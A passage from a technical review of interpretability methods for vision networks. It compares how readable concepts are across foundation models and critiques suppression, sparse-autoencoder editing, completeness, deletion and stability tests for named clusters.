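| Base, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model scored lower than the Base network trained with labels on all three measures of readability. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, the Base network still scored highest at 73.8%, but DINOv3 and CLIP were close behind at 72.4% and 72.2%. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained far lower, at 64.9% and 57.8%. The evidence that people find the concepts harder to locate is therefore much stronger for DINOv2 and SigLIP than for DINOv3 and CLIP.

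The plausibility scores are close together, and even descriptions paired with images from the wrong direction average 0.19. Small changes in wording can affect the score as much as the choice of network. For example, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290 and "stingray" scored 0.261, a bigger difference than between the best and worst networks. Still, the differences between networks are too consistent to be chance, and the Base network also beat the four foundation models when six other models were used for scoring. Colin and colleagues don't give an agreement score for unrelated descriptions, so their agreement scores can be used to rank the networks but not to tell how closely people agreed.

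DINOv2 had the highest confidence but the lowest localizability and agreement, and only SigLIP had lower plausibility. The models' average confidence ratings differ by just 0.3 points on a five-point scale, which is too little to show that DINOv2's concepts feel especially clear. But people felt about as sure of the concepts they understood poorly as of those they understood well. This is a reason to be cautious about named clusters in general, because often the only evidence for a name is that a researcher looked at a few images and found the common property obvious.

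Colin and colleagues tested only the final representation of each network, so their results don't show whether early concepts are more or less readable than late ones. They also chose directions that help identify ImageNet classes, which probably favours objects and their parts over colours and textures.

### What readable networks have in common

More capable networks were not more readable. Across the six transformers, Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance at classifying images, segmenting them or grouping the patches of an object. They conclude that readability and capability are largely independent, but six networks are too few to establish that. The correlations for classification and segmentation ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, which would suggest a substantial trade-off if a larger sample confirmed them.

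Bau and colleagues have better evidence that readability can change even when the network's scores don't, at least for single channels. They rotated the activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it and produce exactly the same scores. But the number of different concepts that Network Dissection could match to individual channels fell by 80%.

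The best predictor of readability in the six transformers was *locality*, which measures how far a direction's activity is concentrated in one part of the image. Colin and colleagues computed it from the heatmaps as

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $x$ lists the values of the heatmap's $n$ pixels, $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is their sum and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 1 if all the activity is in a single pixel and 0 if it is the same everywhere. Its correlation was 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A small bright area over a dog's ear gives people something definite to describe, whereas a heatmap that covers most of the picture leaves them to guess what the bright regions share. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was easier to read than DINOv2.

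Readability was also higher in networks that matched people's judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Matching people on fine visual similarities, such as those between two species of butterfly, made no clear difference. With only six networks, the researchers can't separate the effect of broad similarity from that of locality.

### Replacing people with a computed score

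Human studies are slow and expensive, so several teams have tried to predict their results. Even Colin and colleagues rely partly on computed scores, using CLIP and MPNet to score the descriptions that people write. They acknowledge that these models are biased and can't show whether a description is correct. CLIP was trained on captions, which usually name objects, so it may give too low a score to an accurate description of a colour or surface.

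Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the people in the two-option test with a program. The program chooses the new image that looks most like one of the nine strongly activating images. It measures how similar two images look using LPIPS, which is computed from the activations of a separate network.

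They compared the program's choices with those of Zimmermann and colleagues' participants for four layers of ResNet-50. The match was best in the two earliest of the four, reaching 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is possibly because people judge early channels by how images look and late channels by what the images show, and LPIPS captures the second less well.

Klindt and colleagues then used the score to compare single channels with k-means clusters in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR10. The five images that best represented a cluster looked more alike, on average, than the five that most activated a channel. The clusters also did better in the simulated test, whether the program compared images by average colour, LPIPS or label. The advantage was greatest for colour and smallest for labels, which fits the other evidence that early clusters often reflect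 colour.

People had judged only single channels, however, so the score's agreement with people is untested for clusters. Clusters were also more coherent than channels in networks with random weights. Images in a cluster can therefore look alike because of regularities in the photographs and the network's design, without any training, so readability alone isn't evidence that a network has learned a concept.

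*SemanticLens* is a more recent set of tools for analysing a network's components. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces computed scores for how clear a concept's examples are, how similar two concepts are, and whether one component mixes several concepts. In separate studies with human participants, scores from newer and more capable CLIP models generally matched human perception better. The paper also reports that the scores often outperformed the participants. This can happen on tasks with a known answer, such as finding the image that doesn't belong to a set, but a computed score can't be a better measure of whether people understand a concept than their own judgement.

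### Names for palettes and textures

The low scores for naming early concepts come largely, though probably not entirely, from limited vocabularies. In AlexNet's first layer, raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the automatic labels for the same 57 channels. People could evidently describe these channels, but the vocabulary often lacked a suitable name. It contains 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 parts, but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and it has no entry for a palette such as blue with a patch of white.

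The scoring also works against common colours. Network Dissection marks the positions where a channel's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares this area, *M*, with the area that has a given label, *L*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

The channel gets the label with the highest score and counts as a detector for it if the score is above 0.04. Every pixel in the collection has one of 11 colour labels. A channel marks only 0.5% of the area, so if a colour covers a share *c* of all the pixels, a channel that responds only to that colour can score at most 0.005/*c*. This limit is 0.04 for a colour that covers an eighth of the pixels. A channel that responds only to a more common colour would not count as a detector, and it could instead get the label of a rarer concept that it overlaps slightly by accident. The 11 colours cover one eleventh of the pixels each on average, so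 the most common ones probably cover more than an eighth.

Texture labels cover whole photographs, so a channel that responds only to the dark lines in a striped cloth will leave much of the labelled area unmarked.

Raters accepted the human descriptions for 59% and 49% of the channels in the first two layers, compared with 76% in the fifth. The people who wrote those descriptions could use any words, so the vocabulary can't explain why fewer of the early channels were interpretable. Some early channels may be hard to describe in any words. Others may mix several patterns that a cluster or a direction would separate, so the result for channels may not apply to clusters.

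People may also recognise a palette more easily than they can agree on its name. If one person writes "teal", another "dark green" and a third "cold colours" for the same cluster, comparing their words would understate how well they understood it. Asking them to click on the concept is no better as a test, because a palette belongs to the whole picture. Colin and colleagues also excluded directions that were active on more than 10% of patches, which may have removed some common colours.

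In a fairer test, one person would describe a cluster and another would pick out new members using only the description. For a palette, the wrong options should show the same kinds of object in other colours, so the second person can't succeed by recognising the objects. Running this test on clusters from an early and a late layer of the same network would show whether palettes and textures are really harder to read, which none of these studies measured.

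## Whether the explanations can be checked

People can agree on what a cluster shows and still be wrong about what the network does with it. Suppose a cluster contains foxes, ginger cats and orangutans, and an analyst concludes that the network recognises red foxes by their orange fur. The conclusion depends on three premises:

- *The name is right.* A region belongs to the cluster because it is orange and furry, not because of something that often accompanies orange fur, such as an animal's face or autumn leaves.
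- *The network uses the property.* Later layers draw on it to compute the "red fox" score.
- *The finding recurs.* A similar cluster appears with other photographs, other random starting points and other numbers of clusters.

An analyst who has only looked at the images hasn't tested any of these.

### Testing a cluster called "orange fur"

In this invented case, the cluster comes from image regions in a middle layer of an animal classifier. The table lists each experiment with a result that would count against the explanation.

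| Experiment | Result against the explanation | Premise it refutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recolour the fur grey | The regions stay in the cluster | The name (colour doesn't matter) |
| Add pumpkins and traffic cones | They join the cluster | The name (fur doesn't matter) |
| Add an orange sheepskin rug | It stays out of the cluster | The name (the cluster needs an animal) |
| Suppress the cluster's direction in photographs of foxes | The "red fox" score falls no more than when the analyst suppresses other clusters' directions equally | Use by the network |
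| Cluster new photographs, with new starting points and values of *K* | No new cluster passes the tests of colour and fur | Recurrence |

Passing one kind of test doesn't make up for failing another. If a cluster named "orange fur" really represents autumn woodland, suppressing it may still lower the "red fox" score, because foxes often appear there. The network would then be using the cluster, but the name would be wrong. Or the cluster may contain only orange fur, so the name is right, but the network recognises foxes by their pointed ears instead.

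Some results are ambiguous. Grey copies may leave the cluster because the recolouring looks artificial. To check this, the analyst could use the same software to change the fur to another shade of orange. If the artificial look isn't the cause, the regions should stay in the cluster. If suppressing the cluster has no effect on the score, the network may still use orange fur but rely on the shape of the tail when the cluster is suppressed.

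### How often labels misfire

A name for a direction in a network's activations can fit all the images an analyst has chosen and fail on others. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, looked for a "Brazil" direction in CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP, they found one that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest direction in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps.

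Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often neurons' responses fail to match their labels. They used a ResNet50V2 trained to recognise scenes, whose last hidden layer has 64 neurons. An automatic method had already labelled the neurons, using a vocabulary of about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. For each label, they collected pictures from Google Images and counted how often the neuron responded to pictures with and without what the label named.

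| Label | Neurons | Responds when present (%) | Responds when absent (%) | Responds above 40% of its maximum when absent (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 19.7 |
| Building | 0 | 89.0 | 72.3 | 12.0 |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 98.7 | 70.4 | 7.1 |
| Buffet | 62 | 83.6 | 32.7 | 3.7 |
| Skyscraper | 22, 26, 54 and 63 together | 80.6 | 13.1 | 0.02 |

Neuron 43 responds to almost every picture of a central reservation, but also to most other pictures, so a weak response is little evidence that a picture contains one. Counting only strong responses removes most of the false alarms. Requiring four neurons to respond at once also removes most of them, but misses more of the pictures that do contain skyscrapers.

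Dalal and colleagues misinterpret these rates when they turn them into error margins for new images. About 12.4% of images without a buffet activate the buffet neuron above 20% of its maximum. They conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections at this threshold are wrong. But suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet. Even if all 100 pass the threshold, about 1,225 of the others will too, and 92% of the detections will be wrong. The rarer a concept is, the lower its false-alarm rate has to be for the label to be useful.

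The false-alarm rates also depend on the images. The researchers repeated the measurement on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, after paid annotators had filled in missing labels. At the lowest threshold, the rate for "central reservation" fell from 85.0% to 44.9%, but the rate for "buffet" rose from 32.7% to 40.1%. At that threshold, 13 of the 33 labels tested had reliably lower rates on ADE20K. At the highest threshold, 23 did.

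These figures are for neurons in one network, and clusters may do better or worse. An analyst could test a cluster labelled "orange fur" the same way, by collecting image regions with and without orange fur and counting how many of each fall into the cluster.

### Suppressing a concept inside the network

To test whether networks use the concepts in their connectomes, Kowal and colleagues suppressed them. They shifted an image's activation *z* at one layer away from the concept's centroid *q*:

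$$z' = z - \epsilon\,\frac{q}{\lVert q \rVert_2}$$

where ε sets the size of the shift. They did this for 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, suppressing one randomly chosen concept at each of four layers. As a comparison, they shifted activations in random directions. As ε increased, accuracy on the target class fell faster for concepts than for random directions in every network.

This suggests that later layers use the discovered concepts on average. It doesn't test any particular explanation, because the team chose the concepts at random and averaged the results over the classes. The networks' accuracy reached zero at very different values of ε, so the team rescaled each network's values to run from 0 to 1. The resulting curves don't show how large the shifts were compared with ordinary activations.

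Random directions are a weak comparison for centroids. In a layer with 2,048 channels, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any concept, so moving along it hardly changes how much of that concept is present. But a centroid includes whatever all photographs have in common at that layer.

For example, suppose a layer has three channels, one for orange, one for fur and one that is active in every photograph. The average activation over all regions is (1, 1, 7), and the "orange fur" centroid is (4, 4, 7), which has length 9. With ε = 4.5, the formula subtracts (2, 2, 3.5). The third channel changes most, although it is unrelated to orange fur, so accuracy might collapse even if the network never used orange fur.

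Real centroids overlap this way too. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered DINOv2's activations by k-means and found an average cosine similarity of 0.30 between centroids. After they subtracted the average activation, the similarity was almost exactly zero. In the invented example, subtracting the average from the centroid leaves (3, 3, 0), which contains only orange and fur. It would be a much better test to suppress that direction and compare the effect with that of suppressing other clusters' directions, computed in the same way.

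Suppression can also produce activations that no photograph would. In the same example, a region of grey stone has the activation (0, 0, 7), and the original formula turns it into (−2, −2, 3.5). If the layer sets negative results to zero, the later layers never received negative values during training. Accuracy could fall because the network has lost useful information, or because it is processing activations unlike those it was trained on. Random shifts can cause the same problem, so comparing suppression with them helps a little, but the two may leave the normal range at different values of ε. An analyst could measure how far the altered activations are from the nearest real ones, and trust only results from shifts small enough to stay close.

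### Editing one direction at a time

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, makes it possible to remove only as much of a concept as is present. Stevens and colleagues use one in six steps:

1. Encode the activation *x* as a list of amounts *f*, and rebuild it as $\hat{x}$.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change the amount of one direction, for instance to zero.
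4. Rebuild the activation from the changed list.
5. Add the error *e* back.
6. Compare the outputs for the original and edited activations.

Because of the fifth step, anything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place. The whole procedure reduces to

$$x' = x + (f'_j - f_j)\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the chosen direction and $f'_j$ is its new amount. If a patch of grey stone contains none of the "orange fur" direction, setting the amount to zero leaves the patch unchanged. The result can still be abnormal where the concept is present, since few real foxes have everything except orange fur. The tool of Stevens and colleagues also allows negative amounts, which the autoencoder itself never produces.

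In one test, a classifier using CLIP's activations labelled a photograph "blue jay". Stevens and colleagues selected the bird's wing and found a direction whose example images suggested "blue feathers". When they suppressed that direction, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

This fits their explanation, but the direction could also represent blue jays as a whole, in which case removing it would leave the most similar other bird as the best answer. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the direction is active on other blue birds, such as indigo buntings, and whether suppressing it affects how they are classified.

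In another test, on DINOv2, the researchers also predicted what should stay the same. They trained a linear classifier to label each patch of a photograph, then suppressed a "sand" direction in every patch. The classifier relabelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the other patches barely changed. If the edit had just disrupted the network in general, the other labels should have changed too.

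Stevens and colleagues present these results as examples and find the directions by hand, so the results don't show how often such edits work. The activations also come from layer 11 of 12-layer networks, with at most one more layer before the classifier. The experiments therefore show that a classifier can use these directions, but show little about how the network's later layers use concepts from early or middle depths.

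### How much of a prediction the concepts account for

A set of concepts can pass all these tests and still leave out most of what the network uses. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) measures how much is left out, using a method called HU-MCD. The method takes up to 400 training images of a class and divides them into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained to outline objects. It then clusters the segments by their activations in a ResNet-50.

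Each cluster becomes a small group of directions, called a subspace, instead of a single centroid. This allows a concept such as "wheel" to vary, with one direction for its size, for example, and another for its angle. An extra subspace contains everything the concepts don't cover. An activation *a* is therefore the sum of one part $a_c$ for each concept and a remainder $a_\perp$. The last layer computes a class score as a weighted sum, so the score divides in the same way:

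$$w \cdot a = \sum_c w \cdot a_c + w \cdot a_\perp$$

where *w* is the list of weights for the class (leaving out a constant). The parts always add up to the full score because the remainder includes whatever is missing. The completeness score instead shows how much of *w* itself lies in the concepts' subspaces, with 1 meaning all of it.

| Class | Clusters | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police van | 20 | 0.79 |
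| Beach wagon | 19 | 0.73 |
| Siamese cat | 15 | 0.75 |
| Ox | 15 | 0.67 |
| Tailed frog | 14 | 0.68 |
| Container ship | 13 | 0.67 |
| Golden retriever | 13 | 0.67 |
| Hummingbird | 12 | 0.69 |
| Zebra | 12 | 0.69 |
| Airliner | 11 | 0.65 |

Even for police vans, the concepts leave out about a fifth of what the last layer responds to, and for airliners they leave out about a third.

Classes with more clusters tend to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.82 across the ten classes. This would happen even with meaningless clusters, because more directions cover more of the space. In a layer with 2,048 channels, *d* random directions cover on average *d*/2,048 of the squared length of *w*. A completeness score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for the same number of random directions.

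A high score doesn't show that the concepts are named or divided correctly, because it measures only what the whole set covers. The score stays the same if the analyst renames "orange fur" as "autumn leaves". It also stays the same if the analyst replaces two concepts, such as orange fur and pointed ears, with two different mixtures of them, since both pairs span the same subspace.

The score can be split exactly only at a layer followed solely by linear operations, which in ResNet-50 means the end of the network. Grobrügge and colleagues suggest extending the method to earlier layers by approximating the layers after them with a linear model. For now, the completeness scores don't cover palettes and textures in early layers.

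### Deleting concepts from the picture

Deletion tests hide a concept's pixels instead of changing its activations. Grobrügge and colleagues hide the concepts in a photograph one by one, starting with the one that contributes most to the score, and record how quickly accuracy falls. In the insertion test, they start with everything hidden and reveal the concepts in the same order. If the importance scores are right, accuracy should change sharply at the start of both tests.

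A test on 500 photographs from the ten classes compared HU-MCD with ACE and with MCD, the method HU-MCD extends. HU-MCD did best at deletion. At insertion it was better than MCD or about equal to it, while ACE performed close to chance.

Part of this advantage comes from how HU-MCD hides pixels. It adapts layer masking, which passes a mask through the network along with the image and discards activations that depend only on hidden pixels. The original version fills the area around a segment with averages of nearby visible pixels. Because SAM's outlines follow objects so closely, this could erase a tyre's shape. HU-MCD therefore starts masking only after the first convolution, so that information from a narrow band around the segment still reaches the network. For segments covering more than a quarter of the image, it trims the edges so that a background doesn't reveal the outline of the object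 in front of it.

When Grobrügge and colleagues replaced this scheme with a plain grey fill, HU-MCD did worse on both tests. Cropping and enlarging the segments, as ACE does, gave about the same result as the grey fill. The comparison with ACE therefore doesn't separate the quality of the concepts from the quality of the masking.

Bianchi and colleagues ran deletion tests on 5,000 images to compare ABC with CRAFT. For each concept, they zeroed the areas where its map was in the top 5% and measured the fall in the class score. They removed concepts both cumulatively and one at a time. Either way, removing the concepts that each method ranked as more important caused larger falls. Removing ABC's top concept had a bigger effect than removing CRAFT's, but the results were otherwise similar.

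Testing both ways is useful because one concept can substitute for another. For example, if a network can recognise a police van by either its lettering or its roof lights, removing them one at a time can make both look unimportant.

Deleting pixels, like using a heatmap, is a better test of which region of a picture matters than of which property does. If hiding a fox's fur lowers the "red fox" score, the analyst still needs to test a grey copy of the picture to find out whether the colour matters.

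### Readable segments from an outside model

HU-MCD also did well in a study with 41 people. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, along with five groups of example segments from the same class. They chose the group they thought the region belonged to, and could choose up to three groups or none. They also marked the groups they recognised and described them in one or two words.

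| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct choices (%) | 70.2 | 42.9 | 31.2 |
| Concepts marked as recognisable (%) | 67.1 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

MCD's concepts were easier to recognise than to tell apart, and Grobrügge and colleagues report that many of them looked alike.

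The HU-MCD paper attributes the method's better results partly to SAM, which learned from outlines drawn by people. SAM's segments make the concepts more readable, but some of that readability comes from outside the network under study. Even if ResNet-50 represented dogs in a way that didn't correspond to their parts, SAM would still supply neat segments of ears and paws. HU-MCD clusters the segments by ResNet-50's activations, so the network influences which segments are grouped together. To measure how much, an experimenter could run HU-MCD on a ResNet-50 with random weights and repeat the study.

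### Whether the same concepts come back

Training two identical autoencoders from different random starting points can produce quite different directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured the difference by pairing each direction in one run with a direction in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\Pi}\,\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Tr}(D^{\top}\Pi D')$$

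*D* and *D′* list the *n* unit-length directions from the two runs, and Π is the pairing. The result is the average cosine similarity between paired directions, so it is 1 if both runs found the same directions.

For TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2, stability over four runs was only about 0.5. Older methods, such as variants of NMF, were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Changing 5% or 10% of the training images had about the same effect as changing the random seed. In one example, the second most important direction for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in the other (similarity 0.58).

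A stability of 0.5 could mean that half of the concepts return in another run and half are new, which is the reading Fel and colleagues suggest as a first approximation. The average would also be 0.5 if every direction had moved by 60 degrees and none had returned exactly. An analyst who wants to rely on a particular direction should therefore compare it with its match in the other runs.

One proposed remedy is to require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or to stay close to such an average. In practice, the method builds these averages from k-means centroids. This reportedly makes the directions much more stable.

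Brzozowski and Chung argue that the improvement comes from the starting point. Every run in the original comparison used the same centroids as its initial directions, so the runs agreed perfectly before training started. The standard autoencoders had to converge from different random starting points.

When Brzozowski and Chung gave the new design random starting points too, its advantage disappeared. After training on 50 million tokens (pieces of text), the average distance from a direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35 for the new design and 0.17 for the standard one (0 means identical). This experiment used a small language model, so the numbers may differ for images, but the objection to the original comparison also applies to vision networks.

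The same objection applies to ordinary clustering. If an analyst runs k-means twice from the same starting centroids on the same images, the clusters will match whether or not they are meaningful. Repeating the run is useful only if the analyst changes something that could plausibly affect the result, such as the starting centroids or the images.

The number of concepts is one such choice. Bianchi and colleagues warn that changing the number of directions in NMF can produce completely different directions. Their method tries several numbers and keeps the one that gives the most coherent concepts. This automates the choice but doesn't make the concepts stable. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that another way of choosing the number of segments could change their connectomes. They don't consider this serious because their method consistently gives meaningful segments, but two different divisions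 of a photograph can both be meaningful.

A larger *K* might split the "orange fur" cluster into close-ups of fur and whole foxes. This would be less damaging than losing the cluster, as long as the smaller clusters still passed the tests of colour and fur.

The measure of similarity matters too. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, compared images by which neurons were active, ignoring how strongly. For a photograph of a stage, the nearest images by this measure showed people in stage-like places. The nearest images by Euclidean distance, which k-means uses, included a spider web and a dishcloth. A concept found with one measure may therefore be missing with another, though the researchers judged this example by eye.

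Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN has no random starting point, so repeating it on the same images gives the same clusters and doesn't show whether they are reliable. In a new sample of images, a rare concept may fall below the minimum cluster size by chance. If random samples contain six examples of the concept on average and the minimum is five, a sample has only about a 71% chance of containing enough. Two independent samples would both contain enough only about half the time, even if the network represented the concept perfectly.

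A missing cluster is weak evidence that the network has not learned a rare concept. The analyst could collect more images that should show the concept, compare their activations with the original cluster, and use them to test the cluster's name again.
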